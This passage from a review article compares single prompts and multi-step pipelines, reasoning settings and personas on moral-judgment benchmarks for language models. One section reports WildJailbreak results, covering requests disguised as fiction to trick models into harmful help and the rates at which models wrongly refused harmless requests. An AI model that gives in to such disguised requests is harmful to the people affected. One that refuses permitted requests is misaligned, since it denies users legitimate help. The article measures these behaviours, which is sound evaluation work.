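So a four-point lead for a pipeline over a single prompt on this test would have been very little evidence that the pipeline was better. With 1,000 cases and the same rate of disagreement, chance would almost never produce a lead that large. But a bigger test doesn't remove the effect of format. Removing it requires a single prompt that offers the same possible verdicts as the pipeline, keeps its instructions in the same place and also puts the reasoning first.

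### Changing ethical framework between steps

A model's reasoning may shift between steps even if the verdict is stable. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, looked for changes of ethical framework from one step to the next. They had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B answer each of 1,200 moral questions in a single call, with four written steps: identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate the case from several perspectives, and reach a judgment. For each step, another model then divided 100 points among five ethical theories according to how much the step relied on each.

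The leading theory changed between consecutive steps 55–58% of the time, and only 16–18% of answers kept the same leader throughout. If each step's leader were drawn at random from the five theories, these figures would be 80% and under 1%, so the answers show some continuity. A change of leader can also be very slight, because a typical leader had only about 35 points. If duties led consequences by 36 to 34 in one step on the nurse's case and trailed by 34 to 36 in the next, this would count as a switch, though the reasoning had hardly changed. Three people rated the answers' coherence and gave the same average, about 81 out of 100, to answers that kept one leader and answers that switched, though they did not see the framework labels.

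All three models relied most on utilitarianism at the third step. Huang and colleagues tried to keep all four instructions neutral, but they suspect that their instruction may be partly responsible, since "multiple perspectives" could prompt a model to weigh costs and benefits. Separate stages for risk and benefit are not neutral, and would presumably push the reasoning toward consequences much more strongly.

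Whether a model switches moral theories as it reasons is only weakly related to whether its answer is right. Answers that kept one leading theory matched the benchmark labels 63.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for answers that switched at every step. GPT-5 did 6.7 points better when it kept one theory, but Llama did 2.2 points better when it switched.

Switching was more strongly related to how easily the models were persuaded. Huang and colleagues took 40 answers from Llama and Qwen, 20 switching and 20 steady, and tried three kinds of persuasion on each. The models changed or modified their judgment in 88.3% of attempts on the switching answers and 68.3% on the steady ones. Most of the difference came from arguments about consequences, which worked on 80% of the switching answers and 40% of the steady ones. Appeals to authority worked on nearly all the answers in both groups. Because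 each answer was used three times, the 120 attempts are weaker evidence than attempts on 120 different answers would be.

In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models and 100 scenarios, a four-step prompt scored 60.8% when models could mix moral theories, compared with 53.8% for a free-form prompt. Requiring a single theory lowered the four-step score to 53.4%, about the same as free-form answers with or without that restriction. The single-theory scores are averages over all five theories, some of which probably suited the case badly. The seven-point gain from the steps matters more here because it came within one call. If it holds up on more than 100 scenarios, a pipeline would have to improve on the four-step prompt to show that separate calls add anything.

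### When more reflection makes things worse

In one small informal experiment, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 became less accurate and less confident as prompts demanded more reflection. The first prompt asked for an immediate answer, the second for step-by-step reasoning, and the third for an argument against the model's initial intuition. The fourth had the model make an argument, challenge it and then decide. Each prompt ran with thinking on and off, on 100 items from ETHICS, 100 from a test on the morals of Aesop's fables, and 100 dilemmas used to measure only confidence.

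The experimenter warns that the last two prompts may have pushed the model to switch its answer, whether or not it had reasoned any better. With an early version of the last prompt, the model scored about 30% on ETHICS, where guessing between two options would get about half right, so the prompt must have led it to abandon correct answers. Milder wording raised accuracy to roughly 60–70%. Turning thinking on also seemed to lower accuracy, especially on the fables, which is harder to explain by adversarial wording. But the experiment tested only one model on a few questions, some of which it may have seen in training. The results only justify testing whether a stage that challenges the verdict does harm.

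What a model reflects on seems to matter, as well as how much it writes. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) examines two open models, Llama-3.1 and OLMo-3, whose choices sometimes departed from their own moral judgment. Asking them to think about what was at stake before acting moved their choices back toward that judgment more than a non-moral task of the same length did, which makes it less likely that any extra text would have worked. On OLMo-3, naming the relevant norm produced about a third of the effect, though the estimate ranges from 18% to 64%, and the token limit cut off most of the model's reasoning before it finished. Even so, a short reminder in a single prompt may provide some of the benefit of longer deliberation.

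### Tests on newer models

Results from the second half of 2026 suggest that reasoning can reduce mistakes in answering the question while hardly changing the underlying moral view. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave ten models 20 dilemmas, asking in some prompts whether they approved of an action and in others whether they opposed it. A consistent model that says yes to one should say no to the other. Without thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned toward "no" on both, with a bias of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. Thinking reduced the bias by 0.70. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the bias toward whichever option came last in the prompt, but left a bias toward one of the answer words.

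Huang also had models rate how acceptable each course of action was instead of answering yes or no. Going from no thinking to maximum reasoning moved Claude Opus 5's position by only 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1. The dilemmas were well known and may have been in the model's training data. Reasoning could have a larger effect in a case like the nurse's, where an important fact is missing.

*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) tested the same model at five effort settings on 18 dilemmas, such as confidentiality against care. The model reasoned in none of its 720 answers at the lowest setting and in 157 (21.8%) at the highest. Its choices stayed about equally one-sided, scoring between 0.93 and 0.96 out of 1. This measure would miss a switch from one firm choice to the opposite one on a dilemma, but Huang's ratings moved little, so many such reversals are unlikely.

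Both studies also found that asking a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will. In Huang's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 on low effort used no reasoning tokens in 99.1% of calls. A study that reports only the reasoning setting may therefore be comparing two sets of answers produced without reasoning. In a pipeline, the model might reason at some stages and not at others, so a fair test would count the reasoning tokens in every call.

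Reasoning can also change how responsible a model holds someone without changing the verdict, even when responsibility seems relevant to it. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked models about two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had a history of something like heavy drinking or smoking. Five of seven models held that patient more responsible with thinking on than with it off, and the ratings from Claude Haiku and DeepSeek Flash rose by more than 0.7 on a five-point scale. But with or without thinking, the models overwhelmingly chose to allocate the kidney at random. In the human study used for comparison, 67.6% of people gave it to the patient without that history.

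The models' written reasoning usually acknowledged the responsibility and then set it aside as an unfair basis for the decision. On a benchmark that scored agreement with people, thinking would improve the ratings but not the choice, though Hosseini and colleagues point out that there is no consensus that a patient's past behaviour should count. In a pipeline, a stage on responsibility could also get closer to human opinion without changing the final verdict.

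Researchers can no longer turn off reasoning in some of the newest models. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports an October 2026 survey of Claude models in which Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 ran without thinking, while Opus 5.5, which had no option to turn thinking off, ran on low effort. Opus 5.5 may therefore reason before answering even the plainest single prompt, and at every stage of a pipeline.

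## Do several fixed prompts do better than one on moral tests?

Researchers built the first moral pipelines in 2022 and 2023 for models that often got simple moral questions wrong, and these pipelines beat single prompts. In the largest later comparison, which used stronger models, single prompts did better.

### Asking what a rule is for

Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, tested whether models could recognize when people would allow someone to break a rule. Their 148 cases covered three rules: no cutting in line, no interfering with other people's property, and no cannonballing into the pool at a summer camp, which they invented for the study. They treated the majority view of the people they surveyed as the correct answer. Of 86 people, 88% would let a diabetic customer who urgently needed sugar skip the line, and 5% would do the same for a traveller whose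 flight left in three hours.

Their pipeline, MoralCoT, follows a theory of how people judge exceptions. In outline, the model answers these questions, one call at a time:

1. What is the purpose of the rule?
2. Does breaking the rule in this case go against that purpose?
3. Who would gain or lose, and how much?
4. Taking all this into account, is it OK to break the rule?

Each call includes the case and every earlier question and answer, so nothing drops out on the way to the verdict.

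With InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, MoralCoT raised the F1 score from 53.9 to 64.5. F1 combines how often a verdict is right when the model gives it with how many of the cases deserving that verdict the model finds. Jin and colleagues averaged it over "OK" and "not OK", so a model that hardly ever says "OK" gets a low score. Accuracy rose much less, from 64.4% to 66.1%, a difference of two or three cases out of 148. MoralCoT's accuracy varied by about 4 points across four rewordings of the prompt, which is more than the gain in accuracy. Answering "not OK" every time would have been 60.8% accurate.

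The two measures differ because the pipeline mostly replaced one kind of error with another. Wrong prohibitions, where InstructGPT forbade something that people allowed, made up 98.5% of its errors with the direct prompt and 67% with MoralCoT. These averages imply about 18 fewer wrong prohibitions and about 16 more wrong permissions. The model allowed exceptions much more often but was only slightly better at choosing them. Its probabilities also moved away from human opinion. Cross-entropy, an error measure that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, doubled from 1.59 to 3.20.

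InstructGPT also did poorly on the intermediate questions. It correctly answered 40% of the questions about a rule's purpose, compared with 37% for random guessing. It did better on harm (54%, against 29% for guessing) and benefit (50%, against 24%). The pipeline may have helped mainly by mentioning the right considerations, even where the model's answers about them were of little value.

The model's explanations for its direct answers support this. On average, they left out 38.5% of the people affected, and 79% of the explanations cited the rule without mentioning the special circumstances. A single prompt listing the same questions might have fixed these omissions, but the main comparison included neither such a prompt nor plain chain-of-thought.

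### "What if" questions on an awkward exam

A year later, Ma and colleagues tried their five-step pipeline, Thought Experiments, on Moral Scenarios, the exam in which each question covers two unrelated stories. In the pipeline, the model writes and answers "what if" questions about each story, then works out its answer from the best of several summaries.

They tested one model, Google's Flan-PaLM 540B. The table gives the accuracy of the first response and of a majority vote over five.

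| Prompt | No examples: first response | No examples: vote | Five examples: first response | Five examples: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 57.1% | 54.0% | 68.0% | 64.3% |
| Chain-of-thought | 53.2% | 50.0% | 75.3% | 78.6% |
| Thought Experiments | 66.2% | 66.3% | 72.7% | 80.5% |

Without examples, the pipeline scored 9 to 16 points higher than the single prompts, while telling the model to think step by step lowered its score by about 4 points. Worked examples removed most of this advantage. Ma and colleagues wrote out the reasoning for five questions, and with these in the prompt, ordinary chain-of-thought scored 2.6 points above the pipeline on the first response and 1.9 points below it on the vote. They say the two sets of examples differed only subtly, with more "if" scenarios in one. Flan-PaLM therefore improved more from five good worked examples in a single prompt than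 from the five steps without examples.

The exam's format probably also lowered the baseline scores. The answer options are pairs such as "Wrong, Not wrong", so a model has to judge both stories and then match its two judgments to a letter. In an informal analysis from 2023, accuracy was 37% higher when each story was a separate question. Part of that rise is automatic, since a model no longer has to get both stories right to score. But when short statements replaced the lettered pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo did as well with both stories in one question as it did with separate questions. Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, regained 63% of its lost accuracy with the same change. Accuracy fell only slightly when the lettered options returned but the model judged each story first. The sample was small, and the problem seemed to disappear with GPT-4.

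Thought Experiments includes a similar remedy. Its summary step has the model write out whether each narrator did wrong, and its last step slightly rewords the answer options. Some of the gain may therefore come from easier answer-matching rather than better moral thinking. But the chain-of-thought prompt also allowed the model to judge the stories one by one, and it did worse than the direct prompt, so format is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Scoring pairs also makes the gain look larger. If errors on the two stories are independent, getting 57.1% of pairs right corresponds to getting 75.6% of single stories right, and 66.2% corresponds to 81.3%, a gain of about 6 points instead of 9.

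Sel, Shanmugasundaram and colleagues (2024), in *Skin-in-the-Game*, ran Thought Experiments on the same exam with other models and compared it with a longer procedure of their own. In theirs, the model:

1. identifies everyone with a stake in the situation;
2. examines the main character's motives;
3. imagines the consequences for each person;
4. imagines being each person and rates the effect on them;
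5. describes the best and worst outcomes and how likely they are;
6. summarizes all this before judging.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mistral-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 42% | 38% | 78% |
| Chain-of-thought | 52% | 37% | 80% |
| Thought Experiments | 54% | 50% | 60% |
| Skin-in-the-Game | 71% | 58% | 86% |

Thought Experiments raised the scores of the two weaker models by 12 points each and lowered GPT-4's by 18, a drop much too large to be chance on 400 questions. But Skin-in-the-Game, which also has several steps, raised GPT-4's score by 8 points. The questions in a pipeline evidently matter a great deal, since two procedures of similar length finished 26 points apart on the same model and exam. The people who designed the procedure reported these gains, and they used the same awkward format.

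### Scaffolds inside one prompt

A single prompt can ask a model to weigh several considerations. In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) tested single prompts with different reasoning instructions on 12 open models with 3 billion to 123 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All 12 models received four prompts. The first asked only for a verdict, and the second asked the model to reason freely before giving one. The third had the model reason from a standard list of human values and then from care ethics, which emphasizes empathy and relationships. The fourth, called first-principles reasoning, had the model set out the basic facts, relate them to the values at stake, and derive a conclusion.

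Averaging their published accuracies over the four datasets gives this comparison by model size:

| Model size | Verdict only | Free reasoning | Values and care ethics | First principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (five models, 3–8 billion) | 60.1% | 62.9% | 63.9% | 67.5% |
| Medium (four models, 12–15 billion) | 62.0% | 65.9% | 65.5% | 69.0% |
| Large (three models, 32–123 billion) | 66.9% | 70.5% | 70.7% | 73.5% |

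The first-principles scaffold beat a prompt asking only for a verdict by about 7 points at every model size. Chakraborty and colleagues say in one place that small models benefit most and in another that larger ones do, but the average gain varied little with size. The comparison with free reasoning is more informative, because both prompts let the model write before it answers. The first-principles scaffold beat free reasoning by 4.6 points for small models and about 3 for the others. The scaffold based on values and care ethics was hardly better than free reasoning.

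The researchers tested six scaffolds, including harm-benefit analysis and stakeholder analysis, on only two models, Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral-Nemo 12B. First-principles reasoning had the highest average, and step-by-step and stakeholder prompts did about as well. Prompts about consequences and "what if" alternatives were less consistent. The discussion of the results does not call harm-benefit analysis either strong or weak. The researchers chose first-principles reasoning using the same four datasets on which they then tested all 12 models, so its lead is probably slightly overstated.

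The gains also depend on what counts as correct in each dataset. In the largest dataset, Value Kaleidoscope, the model judges whether a value supports or opposes an action. GPT-4 wrote the labels and people checked them. All three large models did better on it with free reasoning than with first principles. In UniMoral, the correct answer is what a particular person chose. In one item, the model must predict whether a self-described people pleaser would want a man to expose a company's negligence at the risk of his life. A scaffold could help with that kind of prediction without improving moral judgment.

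The other two datasets are the duties part of ETHICS and Jin and colleagues' 148 cases about breaking rules. On the rule-breaking cases, nine of the 12 models scored below 60.8%, the score from always answering "not OK". With first-principles reasoning, all 12 scored above it. This is a real improvement, though some of it only brought the models up to the level of a constant answer. Huang and colleagues found that even recent models (GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B), using the four-step single-call prompt, scored below 88.3% on the virtue part of ETHICS, the score from always giving the more common answer.

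### Ten prompt designs on the same tests

The broadest comparison is by Thomas and colleagues, who ran ten prompt designs on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 between August 2025 and January 2026. Newer models have since replaced all four. Seven of the designs are single prompts, counting the role prompt, which carries a short acknowledgment that the model wrote beforehand. The other three use several calls:

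- **Plan-and-Solve** has the model make and carry out a plan in one call and state the final answer in another.
- **Thought Experiment** adapts the five steps of Ma and colleagues.
- **Self-Correct** has the model answer, look for mistakes in its answer and revise it, up to three times.

In the table, accuracy and calibration error are averages over the four models. "Edited sentences" are the slightly changed versions of ETHICS items. Calibration error is ECE on ETHICS, where lower is better.

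| Design | ETHICS | Scruples | Edited sentences | Calibration error | Normalized competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 92.2% | 47.3% | 92.4% | 0.07 | 0.847 |
| Chain-of-thought | 91.5% | 46.8% | 92.4% | 0.10 | 0.827 |
| Role prompt | 91.8% | 55.7% | 91.6% | 0.05 | 0.934 |
| Five examples | 93.1% | 54.2% | 92.5% | 0.07 | 0.948 |
| Five examples with reasoning | 92.7% | 58.9% | 91.4% | 0.07 | 0.967 |
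| First principles | 90.3% | 54.6% | 90.5% | 0.10 | 0.845 |
| Values and care ethics | 88.3% | 52.7% | 88.0% | 0.11 | 0.686 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 92.3% | 52.4% | 91.8% | 0.06 | 0.894 |
| Thought Experiment | 82.3% | 28.9% | 80.4% | 0.16 | 0.136 |
| Self-Correct | 78.8% | 41.7% | 78.4% | 0.11 | 0.143 |

The last column can easily mislead. A competence score of 0.143 doesn't mean that Self-Correct was right 14% of the time. Thomas and colleagues rescale the results on each test so that the worst gets 0 and the best gets 1:

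$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{lowest accuracy}}{\text{highest accuracy} - \text{lowest accuracy}}$$

Applying this to the ten averages in each column closely reproduces the published scores. Self-Correct had the lowest accuracy on ETHICS and on the edited sentences, so it gets 0 on both, even though nearly four in five of its verdicts were right. On Scruples it gets (41.7 − 28.9) / (58.9 − 28.9) = 0.43. The average of 0, 0.43 and 0 is 0.14. If the study had included a worse design, Self-Correct would have scored higher with the same answers.

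Raw accuracy was still higher with the simpler prompts. On ETHICS, Thought Experiment scored about 10 points below the direct prompt and Self-Correct about 13 points below. The prompt with five examples and reasoning beat the direct prompt, but almost all of its lead came from Scruples. On ETHICS the two differed by half a point. First-principles reasoning, which had helped the open models a lot, scored slightly below the direct prompt on ETHICS and 7 points above it on Scruples.

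Every design scored low on Scruples. The models had to choose one of five verdicts on each Reddit story, and more than half of the votes in the full dataset blame the other party. If the test items resembled the full dataset, a model that always blamed the other party would probably have beaten the direct prompt.

### What kind of mistakes did the long pipelines make?

Most of the extra mistakes with Thought Experiment were acceptable acts that the models judged unacceptable. Out of every 100 ETHICS items, the models correctly called about 47 unacceptable with either the direct prompt or Thought Experiment. The number they correctly called acceptable fell from about 45 with the direct prompt to about 36 with Thought Experiment. These figures, calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores, are approximate because the two designs ran on different numbers of items, but the pattern appears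 in all four models.

In one example, the original narrator lights a cigarette while getting into a taxi, and the edited one lights it while getting out. The model accepted the edited version with the role prompt, but not with Thought Experiment and Self-Correct. Sel and colleagues found a similar tendency in their own pipeline, where undue pessimism about outcomes caused 31% of the errors, more than any other category.

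Self-Correct has a more obvious weakness, which is that its second prompt tells the model to "find mistakes" in its first answer, whether or not there are any. When first answers are right more than 90% of the time, most criticism of them will be misplaced. The design sometimes helped where first answers were poor. On Scruples it raised Gemini's accuracy from 34.8% to 40.5%, and in a smaller check it raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 23.1% to 46.6%. But giving the models five examples with reasoning helped both more and used far fewer tokens.

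The wrong answers also came with too much confidence. On ETHICS, the average calibration error was 0.16 for Thought Experiment and 0.07 for the direct prompt. On Scruples, it was 0.63 and 0.38. Gemini had the worst result, with 15.4% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.847 on Scruples with Thought Experiment. If its confidence was too high throughout, its average stated confidence was the sum of these two figures, about 100%.

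The Brier score, a second measure based on the squared gap between confidence and outcome, gives the opposite impression on Scruples, where Thought Experiment scored best for three of the four models. For calibration, Thomas and colleagues merged the five verdicts into "someone is at fault" and "nobody is, or it is unclear", and the Brier score apparently uses this easier question. Somebody is to blame in most of these stories, so a confident model can do well without knowing who, which makes the ETHICS figures safer to rely on.

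Thought Experiment was less accurate even though it used many more tokens and took much longer. On ETHICS, GPT-4.1 used 128 tokens per item with the direct prompt, 642 with Plan-and-Solve and 13,823 with Thought Experiment. The estimated average time per question was 4 seconds for the direct prompt and 88 seconds for Thought Experiment.

### Better refusal of harmful requests

The long pipeline did well on WildJailbreak, a set of requests meant to trick a model into helping with something harmful, often by presenting it as fiction. The set also includes harmless requests that look suspicious, so a model can't score well by refusing everything.

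| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled: direct | Harmful requests fulfilled: Thought Experiment | Harmless requests refused: direct | Harmless requests refused: Thought Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.7% | 15.6% | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.1% | 15.9% | 1.0% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 69.1% | 22.2% | 1.0% | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 29.3% | 35.0% |

Three of the models became much harder to trick but refused harmless requests somewhat more often. Claude did not improve. The tendency to look for harm, which lowered accuracy on ETHICS, may be useful here.

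However, the stages may not explain the better results. The first prompt in this version asks whether fulfilling the request would be "safe or unsafe", and the last tells the model to refuse unsafe requests. The direct prompt mentions safety briefly. Such wording has a large effect by itself. When Thomas and colleagues replaced the safety-conscious assistant in GPT-4.1's role prompt with a "typical reasonable adult", the share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 30% to 40%. Some single prompts also matched the pipeline on harmful requests. With five examples and reasoning, Gemini fulfilled 9.2% of them, though it refused 19.2% of the harmless ones. Self-Correct, which also has several stages, made GPT-4.1 easier to trick, raising the share of harmful requests it fulfilled to 60%.

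Each model was tested on only 40 to 45 harmful requests with Thought Experiment, so GPT-4.1's 15.6% is seven requests. The improvement over 48.7% is still too large to be due to chance.

### How far can these comparisons be trusted?

Thomas and colleagues tested one template for each design, and they say that the long pipelines might do better with improved templates. The template they print for Thought Experiment is for judging safe and unsafe requests. If the version for moral questions kept a similar emphasis on danger, that emphasis could have caused much of the condemnation. Changing one word can also affect accuracy. Their template for values and care ethics includes "Conformity" as a value for the model to consider, and replacing it with "Self-Direction" lowered Claude's accuracy on Scruples by 6.6 points, which is more than the difference between many of the designs.

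The samples for the long pipelines were small. Each model judged 50 to 100 ETHICS items with Thought Experiment and 100 to 200 with Self-Correct, compared with 850 to 1,700 with the direct prompt. Claude's 82% with Thought Experiment is 41 right out of 50, and chance alone could move that figure by about 10 points either way. For a fairer comparison, Thomas and colleagues also compared designs on only the items they shared, combining results from all four models. Plan-and-Solve and the prompt with five examples and reasoning each beat both long pipelines on all three moral tests, by margins that chance alone would produce less than once in 1,000 times. The evidence of a loss is therefore strong for the four models combined but weaker for any one model. GPT-4.1 lost only 4.6 points on ETHICS with Thought Experiment, while Gemini lost 20.

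Two of the best single prompts had advantages that the long pipelines lacked. One included five examples from the same datasets as the test items, which showed the model how these particular annotators or Reddit users tend to judge. The other, the role prompt, included an acknowledgment that Thomas and colleagues selected, typically from ten candidates, because it gave the best results on a separate set of questions. The direct prompt is a fair comparison because it had no examples or selection, and it still beat both pipelines on all three tests.

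A program also searched each reply for a fixed pattern to find the verdict. Long replies give it more chances to miss the verdict or pick up the wrong one, and there are no figures for how often this happened. Gemini's score of 72.4% on ETHICS isn't possible with 100 items, which suggests that some unreadable replies were left out instead of being counted as mistakes. Misread verdicts would still lower the score, but they would hardly explain why nearly all the lost accuracy was on acceptable acts, unless the program made the same mistake repeatedly.

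### Why did Thought Experiments help in 2023 and hurt later?

The effect seems to depend most on the model. When Sel and colleagues used the same procedure on the same exam, GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 12 points and GPT-4 lost 18. A model that already gets most cases right has little to gain from extra stages and can lose many correct answers. But weaker models don't always gain either. Thought Experiments lowered the score of Davinci, an older OpenAI model, from 38% to 35%.

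Staged prompts can also fail when models have plenty of room to improve. On Scruples, the models were wrong more than half the time with the direct prompt, and Thought Experiment made them far worse. One possible reason is that details were lost in the summary. In Ma and colleagues' design, the last step works from the chosen summary and the answer options. A summary can easily hold everything in a one-line story about cutting children's hair, but it may omit details from a Reddit post about several people, their history and a quarrel. If the last call in the later version also relied on the summary, it could not recover those details.

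"What if" questions are more useful for some stories than others. Many items in Moral Scenarios give too little detail, and Flan-PaLM's questions about the haircuts were sensible: was there a reason, and did the children like the result? The short ETHICS items are mostly clear as written. Asking "what if" about a passenger who smokes after leaving a taxi can only add details that aren't in the sentence, and a model looking for moral problems will mostly add bad ones. In the nurse's case, such questions might usefully draw attention to the unnamed medicine, but they might also introduce the assumption that it was for his heart.

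The later test also removed the difficulty with lettered pairs, so a pipeline could no longer gain by making the answers easier to match. These explanations can all be true, but only the effect of the model has direct evidence. None of these studies ran the 2023 prompts unchanged on the 2026 tests.

### One call or several?

None of these studies keeps the questions the same and changes only whether they come in one call or several, so the evidence is indirect. Scaffolds within a single call improved results for open models in Chakraborty and colleagues' tests and for OpenAI models in Huang and colleagues' four-step experiment, so separate calls aren't necessary for a gain. Plan-and-Solve, which uses two calls, matched the direct prompt on ETHICS and beat it by 5 points on Scruples, so a second call isn't harmful in itself. But its first call already includes the request for a verdict, and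 the second does little more than restate the answer, so it is hardly a test of using separate calls for separate parts of a case.

Evidence about individual stages is just as thin. Sel and colleagues added their steps one at a time. The largest gains on Moral Scenarios came from imagining being each person (up to 15 points) and assessing the best and worst outcomes (up to 6 points). But each step's measured gain depends on which steps came before it. Assessing the best and worst outcomes might have added more if it had come first, or nothing if the model had already covered the same dangers while imagining the consequences.

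The 2026 comparison does not test the stages separately on moral questions. However, Thomas and colleagues shortened Thought Experiment for GPT-4.1 on the harmful requests by having the model write one summary instead of three, so it no longer had to choose between them. This halved the number of tokens used, and the model still fulfilled 15.6% of the harmful requests, so at least one of the five steps apparently had no effect on that rate.

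## What do roles such as risk, benefit and precedent add?

The risk prompt in the nurse pipeline might read, "You are a risk officer. List the risks of keeping this patient's secret. Ignore everything else." "You are a risk officer" is a label, "list the risks" is a task, and "ignore everything else" limits what the model considers. A designer could enforce that limit more firmly by leaving parts of the case out of the prompt. A prompt doesn't need all three parts. It can ask for a list of risks without mentioning a risk officer, or tell the model that it is a risk officer and then ask for an overall verdict.

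### Does an expert label make answers more accurate?

Researchers have mostly tested role labels on questions with known answers. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) added personas to the system prompt for 2,410 factual questions and found no improvement in four families of models. Picking the best persona for each question afterwards would have raised accuracy significantly, but with enough personas, one will often happen to give the right answer. Methods for picking the best persona in advance often did no better than picking at random.

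Later results are more mixed. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Labelling a model an expert helped or made no significant difference on 78–100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. But when the label named a very narrow speciality, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on. Giving a model irrelevant details, such as a name or favourite colour, could do more damage, lowering accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case.

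Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, the exam that includes Moral Scenarios, from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. But a "safety monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests a model refused on one test from 53.2% to 70.9%. The researchers argue that a persona affects tone, format and caution, which models learn when developers train them to follow instructions, but can't add to what a model knows.

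Open-ended advice shows a similar pattern. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, put 1,140 questions to GPT-4o mini, with and without a line such as "You are an expert economist", and had Claude Haiku 4.5 score the answers out of five. With the expert line, accuracy stayed at 4.05, depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.82, and clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.72. This could be a problem in a pipeline, because the synthesis stage would receive text that sounds more expert but is no more accurate.

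All these tests used small or superseded models, and none scored moral verdicts. Thomas and colleagues' role prompt did score well on moral tests, but they had selected its wording for that purpose.

### Personas and blame

A label can change the values behind a moral answer as well as its tone. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, using 131 Reddit stories from Scruples. In each story, equal numbers of people had blamed the narrator and the other party, with more than five on each side. The researchers made 500 personas, each combining an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B then rated blame from 1 (the narrator) to 5 (the others).

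A persona's ideology and personality influenced the ratings most, and its social class had no significant effect. The narrator received the most blame under authoritarian-right personas and the least under libertarian-left ones. On average, adding a persona changed the ratings little. GPT-4o's mean rating fell from 2.86 without a persona to 2.72 across a sample of 100 personas, while Llama's rose from 2.61 to 2.71.

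The comparison between traits is not quite fair. The prompt gave age and class in a word or two but described personality in a full paragraph. The paragraph for low agreeableness included "distrust, immorality, selfishness". The prompt also told the model that its decision should reflect every part of its identity. The strong effect of personality may come partly from its longer and more openly moral description. Ideology also had a strong effect, with only a short label, so length can't be the whole explanation.

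Assigning the models a side had a much larger effect than giving them a persona. Liu and colleagues asked the models to imagine being the narrator or the narrator's opponent, and compared the ratings with those of an outside observer.

| The model answers as | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Outside observer | 2.72 | 2.71 |
| Narrator | 3.30 | 3.83 |
| Narrator's opponent | 1.82 | 2.28 |

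The two sides are about 1.5 points apart in both models, on a scale four points wide, while reversing the order of the answer options moved GPT-4o's average by 0.13 and Llama's by 0.34. Llama shifted further when it took the narrator's side, and GPT-4o shifted further when it took the opponent's, so the midpoint between two advocates isn't necessarily where a neutral observer would be.

Liu and colleagues then paired personas that disagreed and had them debate for up to five rounds. Libertarian personas reached agreement more often, while authoritarian ones agreed less often and took longer. Personas low in openness or agreeableness also struggled to reach agreement. Personas that frequently reached agreement tended to be easier to persuade. The probability that the model assigned to its chosen rating rose from roughly 75% to 99% by the last turn, whether or not the rating had changed. Which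 persona spoke first made no significant difference. The stories had split the human voters evenly, so these results can't show which personas had better judgment.

Personas also change answers to general questions about morality. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave 15 models a standard moral questionnaire under 100 personas. Switching persona typically moved an answer by 0.7 to 1 point on a 0-to-5 scale. Repeating a question with the same persona moved the answer by about 0.3 points in the least stable models and by about 0.01 in the most stable, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model can therefore answer consistently under one persona and still be very sensitive to a change of persona.

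The role of the user or the decision-maker can also change a model's moral judgments. In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rated the same acts differently depending on the user's apparent profession. According to *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), models favored autonomy when a patient was making a medical decision, the patient's welfare when clinicians were, and fairness when a committee was. A designer who calls the synthesis stage an "ethics committee" may therefore also be influencing which values it favors. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) compared personas for moral assistants and found none that was best in every context.

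### What did an ethics advocate find?

A role can also add a task that no other part of the system performs. Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) tested this in *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI based Systems* by generating ethical requirements for new software, such as "users can appeal a decision". Their system uses four Gemini 1.5 Flash agents: one drafts the requirements, another checks their wording, an ethics advocate criticises them for gaps in transparency, fairness and data protection, and a fourth outputs the final version. They compared this with a single prompt that gave the same model the same list of values and told it to go through them one at a time.

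They tested both on an app that translates Saudi Sign Language and on a tool that detects fake Arabic reviews. For each, they drew up a reference list in an interview with a researcher who knew the project, which took about half an hour.

| Project | Reference items found: single prompt | Reference items found: agents | Relevant extras only in single prompt | Relevant extras only from agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
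| Sign-language app | 8 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 1 | 12 |
| Fake-review detector | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 4 | 4 |

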